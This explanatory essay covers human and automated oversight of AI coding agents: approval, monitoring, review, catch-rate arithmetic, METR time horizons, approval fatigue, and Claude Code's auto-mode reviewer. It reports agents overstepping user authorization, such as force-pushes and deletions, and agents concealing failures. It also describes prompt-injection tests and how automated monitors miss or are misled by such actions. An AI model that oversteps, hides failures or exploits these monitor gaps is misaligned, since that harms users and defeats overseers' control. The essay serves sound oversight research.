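# Unreviewed work by autonomous AI agents and how much human oversight it needs

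## What agents do and the ways a human can check them

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act as well as answer. When asked about a broken program, a chatbot writes an explanation, whereas an agent opens the files, changes the code and runs the program to see whether the change worked. Depending on its tools, an agent can also send email, spend money, operate a desktop computer or start other agents. Agents are attractive because they can work while the user does something else. As a result, much of what they do is unreviewed work, meaning actions or outputs that take effect without a person having examined them.

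How much human oversight an agent's work needs depends on how the agent behaves when nobody is watching and on how much a person would notice by checking. Both are easier to discuss with a concrete picture of what an agent does minute to minute.

### The agent loop

An agent runs as a loop. A program that developers call the harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run on the computer. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this design for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic documents the same design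 for its own coding agent, Claude Code.

In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks a model to fix the failing tests in a file of login code. Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended. On the first pass, the model requests the command that runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the login file and the test file. On the third, it edits the login file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it makes no tool call and tells the user in one line that the bug is fixed and the tests pass.

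The agent made five tool calls between the user's one-sentence prompt and its own one-sentence reply, and nobody had to look at them. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the machine. Users haven't reviewed that work if they read only the agent's closing summary of it.

The model also decides when the job is finished, unless someone sets a limit. Developers can cap the number of passes or the money spent; a cap of two passes would have stopped the login fix before the edit. During a long job, the conversation can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness then replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may not survive. A user who typed "don't touch the customer database" at nine in the morning can't assume that the model still has that instruction at five.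 Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness includes in every request.

Agents in late 2026 take on much longer jobs than a four-pass bug fix. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts recent models at about a human work week. These figures measure task difficulty, not how long an agent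 runs or how long one can safely leave it alone, since about half the attempts at that length fail. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour Codex run and Claude Code work lasting several days, though these are selected examples. Recent versions of Claude Code also start sessions by default in auto mode, where an automated reviewer (a second model or program) replaces most requests for a person's permission.

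### Four points at which a person can check

The earliest check is action approval, in which a person allows or refuses each step before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a Manual setting in which the agent asks before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). The login fix contains one edit and two test runs, so the developer would see three permission prompts, or only one after marking the test command as trusted. A refusal blocks only the proposed step. The model receives a rejection message and typically reports that it couldn't proceed or tries a different approach, which may lead to the same result.

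Live monitoring means a person or program watches the agent work and can stop it. In Claude Code, the developer can press Escape to cancel the tool call in progress. If the developer does nothing, an agent under live monitoring carries on, whereas one that needs action approval waits.

In output review, a person examines the finished work before anyone uses it. For code, this usually means reading the changed lines, often in a pull request, a proposed change that someone normally reviews before it is merged into the code base. The reviewer sees the result but little of how the agent produced it.

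The remaining check is the after-the-fact audit, in which someone examines the records once the work has taken effect. Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result in a file on the user's machine, which can be used for an audit. An audit comes too late to prevent damage, and its value depends a good deal on whether the damage can be undone. Claude Code copies a file before editing it so that the edit can be undone, but it can't do the same for changes to remote databases, online services or deployed software.

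A person may review a piece of work at some of these points and not at others. Suppose the developer turns off the permission prompts, goes to lunch, and comes back to read every changed line before merging the login fix. Nobody approved or watched the steps, but someone reviewed the output. If a colleague instead answers yes to all three prompts while half-listening to a meeting, then merges the result without opening the file, a person has approved every consequential step but nobody has read the finished work.

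Which arrangement is safer depends on what goes wrong. If the model got the tests to pass by deleting the check for expired passwords, the developer back from lunch has a fair chance of spotting it, because the deletion shows in the changed lines. If the model had instead run a command that uploaded a file of passwords to an outside server, the changed lines would show no sign of it. Only someone approving or watching the steps could have stopped the upload, and only an audit would find it afterwards. A statistic about how much agent work goes "unreviewed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these checks it refers to.

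*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, says that oversight during operation can matter most because a person can still intervene before a decision takes effect. This argument is persuasive for a refused benefit or a wrong diagnosis, but less so for code in a pull request, which does no harm until somebody merges it. Careful review of the finished code may work as well as watching the agent throughout.

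### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on oversight often use older terms, many of them from debates about weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) distinguishes weapons with a human in the loop, which use force only on a human command; weapons with a human on the loop, which select targets and fire by themselves while an operator can override them; and weapons with a human out of the loop, which need no human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the general meanings of the three terms as direct human involvement, human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and human absence.

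With action approval, a human is in the loop, and with live monitoring, a human is on the loop. If the only check is an after-the-fact audit, the human is out of the loop when the agent's work takes effect. Output review doesn't fit this scheme well, because nobody takes part while the agent runs, but nothing takes effect until a person has read the result.

The terms also describe a person's formal role, not whether that person's oversight is useful. Human Rights Watch recognized this early and classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. The EDPS gives a civilian example. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a British police force, began using a program that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers were formally in the loop because they made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score.

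### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades, from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to the levels now used for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each of its five levels after the role left to the user. The paper illustrates all five with the same request for a research report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

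| Level and user's role | How the research gets done | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries and summarizes on request | Direct the whole workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent draft a plan and divide the tasks | Edit the plan, take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
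| 4. Approver | The agent works alone and asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step | Answer those requests |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the full report alone | Read the activity log, use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. In Claude Code, for example, a user can press two keys to change how much the agent may do without asking, and the model stays the same.

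The scale is a good guide to who is supposed to do what, but it is a limited guide to safety, and Feng and colleagues point out some of the limits themselves. They judge a level 5 agent that earns money on its own to be similar in risk to a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. They also ask how designers can keep level 4 approvers from rubber-stamping, and how an agent can reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. Their "user" may also be an AI, so a level 4 agent may have an approver without a person seeing anything it does.

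*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels unchanged and pairs higher levels with stricter controls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates how independent an agent is from whether it may take part in an action at all. Its levels run from A0 to A4. At A0, the agent may only observe. At A2, consequential actions need human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation. At A4, the agent may act within set bounds and delegate authority to other agents.

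Autonomy scales define their highest level differently. One scale collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reserves full autonomy for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight, and no such system is in operation. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, an agent with modest abilities already qualifies if its designer gives the user only a log and an off-switch. When an agent is described as "fully autonomous", it helps to check whether the phrase refers to its ability or its supervision.

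### Agent error and check failure

Assessing unreviewed work requires separate evidence on how often agents err or overstep when left alone and how often a human check would have stopped them. Overstepping means doing something the user did not authorize. A check's catch rate is the share of harmful actions or errors it stops.

Counting only the accidents that happen can hide how much an agent depends on its reviewer. Suppose one agent makes a harmful error in 2 tasks out of 100 and its reviewer catches one of them, while another agent makes 10 such errors and its reviewer catches 9. In both cases one error per hundred tasks gets through, but without reviewers the first agent would cause 2 accidents and the second 10. If *p* is the error rate and *c* is the catch rate, then *p*(1 − *c*) is the rate of errors that get through and *pc* is the rate of errors the reviewer stops. The two rates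 *p* and *c* need separate studies. A trial in which agents work unattended can estimate *p*, and an experiment in which researchers plant errors for people to find can estimate *c*.

A person's catch rate varies with the kind of error and the point of the check, as the uploaded passwords showed, and also with what the machine has already proposed. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough independent thought. Because of it, one can't predict how well an expert will check an agent from how well the expert does the same job unaided.

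To catch a fault, a reviewer also needs the power to act on it. The EDPS describes how in 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so its catch rate would have been zero however many faults its members noticed.

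Human checks can also do harm. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone when the material is too complex for the user to follow. A catch rate doesn't count these errors or the sound actions that a reviewer blocks by mistake.

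## When a human check is worth its cost

Checking an agent's work takes somebody's time whether or not the check finds anything. As before, *p* is the chance of a harmful error and *c* the catch rate. Let *L* be the loss if the error takes effect, and *r* the cost of checking. On average the check saves *p* × *c* × *L*, so it pays for itself when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

The answer can differ a great deal between two jobs that the same agent does on the same afternoon. The numbers here are invented.

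| | Tidying a file that has a saved copy | Sending a payment that the bank can't recall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error (*p*) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss (*L*) | $5 | $50,000 |
| Average saving per check (*p* × *c* × *L*) | $0.20 | $200 |
| Cost of a check (*r*) | $1 | $20 |

The agent makes mistakes ten times as often when editing files as when making payments, yet each check of a file edit loses 80 cents. Each check of a payment returns ten times its cost, and would break even if the reviewer caught only 8% of the wrong payments.

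Real values are harder to estimate. A reversible action has a small *L* only if somebody notices the error in time. A shop can restore yesterday's price list in seconds, but if nobody notices the error for a month, *L* includes a month of sales at the wrong price. The cost *r* includes the reviewer's time, any time the agent sits idle waiting for review, and the effect of any sound actions the reviewer blocks. An overall catch rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who spots every misspelled name but never a wrong account number might catch 80% of errors and prevent hardly any loss. It is better to calculate the saving for each kind of error and add up the results.

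The formula also uses averages, so it understates the case for checking when a single loss would be ruinous. A company that could not survive a $50,000 mistake may sensibly spend more on checks than it expects to save, as people do when they buy insurance. And *p* is hardest to estimate for the agents that seem safest, because a run of clean results only puts an upper bound on it.

### How errors build up over a long task

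An error rate that looks negligible for one step can be serious over a whole job. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, it gets 100 steps right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of finishing without an error drops below half at 69 steps. To finish 100 steps without an error 99% of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

If a reviewer checks every step and corrects 80% of the errors, the rate of remaining errors falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of an error-free run rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The 100 checks stop 0.8 errors on average. At $1 a check, that is $125 for each error stopped, so checking every step is worthwhile only if a typical error costs more than that. One careful reading of the finished work would give the same 82% if it also caught 80% of the errors, as long as the errors are visible in the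 result and nothing irreversible has happened along the way.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, that any error spoils the job, and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents break these assumptions, so 37% can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. It is too pessimistic when an agent corrects its own errors, for example by running the tests, seeing three failures and editing the code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, points out that software is unusually favorable here because programs can verify the output and mistakes surface quickly. In long-range planning, by contrast, there is nothing to check the plan against, and an early error compounds over every later step. An agent that takes "archive the old accounts" to mean "delete" at step 3 may do more damage with each of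 the remaining 97 steps, even if it makes no further mistakes.

Errors also cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had been a coin flip, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. Because the agent fails every time on many tasks, running it again and comparing the answers is a weak check. But a person who learns which tasks those are can spend their checking time there.

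### Why half-success is a poor guide to unattended work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a person needs. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. People easily misread the horizon as the length of job they can hand over without checking, but at that length the agent is predicted to fail half the time.

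According to Faisal, the 50% horizon is now about a human work week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%, at which one task in five still fails.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that an accurate one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. But a rough extrapolation is possible, because METR's curve is based on the assumption that the odds of success shrink by the same factor each time the task length doubles. In the May figures, the odds fall from 4 to 1 at 1.5 hours to even at 12 hours, which is three doublings. Extended to shorter tasks, the curve reaches odds of 99 to 1, or 99% success, at about 45 seconds.

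The 45-second estimate is unreliable. In a March note on modeling choices, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. With both adjustments at their largest, the same extrapolation gives about 20 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so METR's assumption fails in the range that matters here. The task length at which an agent is right 99% of the time is still probably a small fraction of the headline number, but nobody has measured it.

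The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters more to somebody deciding what to leave unchecked this week, who needs the level, than to a forecaster, who cares mostly about the trend.

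A failure in METR's sense also differs from a harmful error in the cost formula. An agent that gives up and reports that it is stuck has failed but done no damage. If a wrong answer is obvious and the task is easy to retry, a person can reasonably leave an agent alone with tasks at its 50% horizon. A bank transfer takes a human two minutes, well within any current horizon, but may still deserve a check every time. A run can also count as a success and still be unacceptable. According to Metavert, when METR reviewed runs automatically scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

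METR acknowledges that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. In a January note, METR (2026) adds that none of the tasks involves back-and-forth with a person. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates and that few of its tasks call for judgment. In one that does, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff found none good enough to use.

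Results on real work are lower and very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from METR's chart. At 80% success, Faisal gives the horizons in the internal data as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, and the projections were 33 and 41 times as long. The exact multiples deserve little weight because they depend on converting a general capability index into METR's hours. The direction agrees with *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks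 from the research group Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the group's standard for employees. For oversight, the spread between task types probably matters more than any single horizon, because a team that applied one rule to training-run checks and inference code would check too much of one or too little of the other.

### Why catch rates fall

The calculations so far hold *c* at 80%, which assumes that a reviewer's performance stays constant. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is the classic argument that it doesn't. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarize the irony this way: as an automated system does more, the operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. For example, an accountant who used to reconcile the books by hand might now approve an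 agent's reconciliations. The dull, routine entries taught her what normal looked like. She is still needed for the strange entries, but she now has less practice and knows less about what happened earlier in the month.

Automation bias lowers *c* even when the reviewer's skill is intact. The radiologists still knew how to read a mammogram, but their accuracy fell when an AI gave them wrong suggestions. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish automation bias from two related effects. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own, and complacency makes them pay less attention to a system that usually works. A permission prompt encourages both because it shows the agent's choice first and the right answer is nearly always yes.

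Complacency tends to lower *c* as *p* falls. Suppose an agent's harmful error rate drops from 5% to 0.5% of actions, and its reviewer goes from catching 80% of errors to catching 40%. The average saving from each check shrinks twentyfold. But the share of actions in which an error gets through also falls, from 1% to 0.3%, and would be 0.5% even if the reviewer caught nothing. So Bainbridge's irony can hold while the work as a whole becomes safer. The danger is that people respond to the better agent by trusting it with payments as well as files, which raises *L* while *c* is falling.

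### The claim that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to agents and extend it. They start from the premise that neither testing before release nor reading finished outputs will catch enough errors, so somebody has to supervise agents while they run. Agent products make this supervision close to impossible. Users are expected to act as safety inspectors while trying to get something done, and the plans, tool calls and reasoning arrive faster than anyone can read them. Repeated approval requests lead to approval fatigue. Handing over the work also weakens the knowledge that good supervision needs, and beginners who start out with agents may never acquire it.

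They then describe how poor oversight could reinforce itself. Developers train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals would favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of oversight worse.

As remedies, the paper suggests that companies building agents ask for approval only where human judgment matters, group related changes so that a person can assess them together, and have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. Organizations using agents can schedule breaks, rotate staff, have experts regularly do the job without AI, and bar anyone who profits from an approval from giving it. The paper also suggests planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers notice them.

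These measures change *r* as well as *c*. Asking reviewers to form their own view first is probably the most direct way to prevent anchoring, but it can take nearly as much work as doing the task by hand, so it makes sense for irrevocable payments but not for file edits. Asking for fewer approvals reduces the total work of reviewing and may make reviewers more attentive to those that remain. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and the risk that managers will use data on reviewers' attention to rate their performance.

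The evidence for this argument is strongest for the claim that people check AI poorly. The paper cites studies in which users treated fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy. In the study closest to this topic, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that the agent's plan faithfully described what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is evidence of a low catch rate, but it doesn't show that the same developers used to be better at catching errors.

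The evidence that human oversight gets worse over time is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite recordings of brain activity that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and they call this initial evidence. But the participants weren't supervising an agent, and the recordings didn't measure how many errors people catch. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on developers' own accounts of how numbing their work has become. Those accounts are believable, but developers who write about their boredom aren't a representative sample. Research on older kinds of automation makes it plausible that people who supervise agents will lose skill too, but in that research the loss comes from no longer doing the task. An expert who supervises an agent but still does part of the job by hand might lose much less, which is presumably why the paper recommends doing so.

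Mitchell and colleagues infer the training loop and describe it as potential. Some parts of it are supported by evidence that users prefer models that flatter them and that agents in some experiments have concealed their failures. None of the work they cite shows that training on tired reviewers' approvals has made an agent harder to oversee. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan that an agent is already carrying out. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

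Their proposal to plant errors could settle much of this. If one action in 1,000 contains a real error, someone who reviews 200 actions a week will see one about every five weeks. That is too rare to keep the reviewer alert or to let an employer estimate *c*. Planting an error in one of every 50 actions would add four a week. An employer could then compare reviewers' catch rates in their first month with their rates six months later, and with the rates of colleagues who had kept doing the work by hand.

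## Experiments on approving an agent's actions one by one

Anthropic has already run a test much like the one Mitchell and colleagues propose, in which it planted a dangerous action and counted who stopped it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results. Anthropic published it in August, when it made an automated reviewer the default on most of its plans.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

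Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

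The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often their decisions differed, and the remaining cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

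Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, though approval fatigue is still the natural explanation. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose at random when each command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may include more people who click quickly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the same person changes. It compared reviewers' early and late decisions on agents' pull requests and found that approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.

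Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, though. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. If every tester had stayed as alert as the early group, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Many testers may have already been in the habit of clicking yes from their ordinary work.

A drop in the share of errors caught from 17% to 5% can still determine whether a check is worth making. In the invented payment example, each check cost $20 and 0.5% of the $50,000 payments contained an error. At the start of the session, a reviewer who catches 17% of the errors saves an average of $42.50 per check, which is more than the check costs. By the end, the reviewer catches only 5% and saves $12.50, which is less than the check costs.

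### How far the 13.6% carries over to real work

The testers had none of their own data at stake and may mainly have wanted to finish a paid job. A developer who sees a command aimed at her own project has more reason to stop, and might recognize a folder name that a stranger wouldn't. Both differences suggest 13.6% is too low for real work. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was blatant. In real work, an agent's overstepping often looks like a sensible next step, which makes it harder to spot.

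Developers' own accounts suggest that this inattention also occurs outside the test. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample isn't representative, and a survey can't measure a catch rate, but the results show that some developers who review code carefully don't take the same care with permission prompts.

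The comparison with auto mode also has gaps. Every planted command was dangerous, so a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the study doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% depends on how auto mode handles those few and is less precise than 1,053 sessions would suggest. Anthropic also chose the commands, and it was testing its own product to support a decision to make that product the default.

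These are good reasons not to quote 13.6% as the catch rate of human approval in general, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between that figure and auto mode's 89%. If developers at work were four times as good as the testers, they would still stop only 54% of such commands. However, auto mode's 89% is also for blatant commands, and it does worse on subtler ones.

### What a second checker adds

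In this study, adding human review to auto mode would have helped very little. Auto mode alone missed 116 commands, and the testers refused 6 of those, so the two together would have missed 110. This would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding auto mode to the testers' review would have helped much more, cutting their misses from 910 to 110.

If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, in line with their overall refusal rate. They refused 6, or 5%, a shortfall that chance would rarely produce. The commands that got past auto mode were apparently harder for people to catch too. Multiplying the two miss rates, as people often do when they combine safeguards, would therefore have underestimated how many commands got past both checks.

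The cost of catching each extra dangerous action depends on how rare such actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is as dangerous as the planted commands. A person who was as attentive as the testers and reviewed everything auto mode allowed would stop one additional dangerous action in about 175,000 prompts. Reviewing that many prompts at five seconds each would take about 240 hours. If the reviewer's time costs $50 an hour, the second check is worth having only where a typical dangerous action would do more than about $12,000 of damage.

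The study didn't test a fresh and knowledgeable reviewer, who might catch far more than 5% of what auto mode misses. Still, a second checker is more useful if it has different information from the first, because a second person glancing at the same permission prompt is likely to miss the same things. Someone who reads the finished code, for instance, can find faults that no prompt would reveal.

### How auto mode decides

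Anthropic's documentation for these settings, *Choose a permission mode*, describes how Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies any rules the user has set to allow, refuse or ask about particular actions, except allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run almost any code. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, a separate model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default).

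In the login fix from earlier, the edit to the login file would go through unchecked, because the developer can inspect and undo it later. The command that runs the tests would go to the reviewer, unless the developer had a narrow rule allowing it. A command to upload the password file would also go to the reviewer, and it clearly breaks the default rules against sending sensitive data outside.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's commentary or the results of the tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives the reasons. An agent can make a persuasive case for a bad action, for example that the user has implicitly approved it, and a reviewer that never reads the argument can't be swayed by it. Claude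 Code also withholds tool results because they can contain hostile text from a web page or file. A separate program scans incoming results for such text and warns the agent.

The reviewer doesn't see the agent's commentary or the tool results, so if the agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. But when Anthropic tried showing the reviewer this extra information, it did worse on a set of real actions in which agents had overstepped. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

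The default rules cover more than twenty kinds of action in Anthropic's March description, and the company has added many since. They include:

- destroying data irreversibly or sending it outside the organization
- weakening security, for instance by turning off logs
- using login credentials that the agent happened to find
- changing live systems or shared resources, or skipping a required review

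The reviewer doesn't always block an action that matches one of these rules, because the user may have asked for exactly that action. It therefore also has to judge whether the user authorized the action, and it is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorized. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them from the shared server, and "cancel my job" doesn't authorize canceling whichever job has the most similar name.

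Users can add limits in conversation. If a user says "don't push", meaning that the agent should not send its changes to the shared repository, the reviewer blocks any push until the user lifts the ban. The harness can drop early instructions, including this one, when it summarizes a long session, so Anthropic recommends that users who need a guarantee set a fixed rule in the settings.

### Auto mode's error rates

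The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons step by step over the same information and can clear the action. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions in March.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 by Anthropic staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
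| Real overstepping actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also clears some actions that the first stage was right to flag. This is probably worthwhile for somebody editing a website, but a team whose agent can alter a bank's payment system might reasonably accept more interruptions to reduce the risk.

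Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistaken. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, auto mode would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions among 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones. These mistakes are tolerable because the agent usually tries another way, so a block rarely ends the job.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for unreviewed work, because it comes from agents that were trying to help and went too far. It is also the least precise, since 17% of 52 cases is about 9 misses, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overstepping that nobody noticed, and auto mode's miss rate on those cases could be quite different.

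In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it took the user's request to "clean up the PR" (the pull request) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action, which is weak evidence of consent if people approve most things without thinking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

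Anthropic has changed the reviewer since March, so the 17% may no longer hold. One improvement came from a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against some of the attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed its attacks to be hard, so 7% isn't an estimate for everyday work either.

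Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or file is meant to redirect the agent. Three Claude models each went through 72 scenarios ten times, and none of the attacks succeeded. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, because nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. With every permission check turned off, attacks on the latest Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

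OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, which runs most actions inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what they can reach. A second agent reviews requests to go beyond it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. The agent found a safer way after four of the seven refusals, and the other three led to a question to the user. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overstepping, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it guarantees nothing and that testers found ways to mislead it. They also caution against relying on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

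Independent tests of auto mode have been less favorable than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found only a modest reduction in harm when an OpenAI model served as the reviewer.

### When the decision returns to a person

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then shows ordinary permission prompts again, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. A user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and retry one with manual approval. In a session with no user to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of the job.

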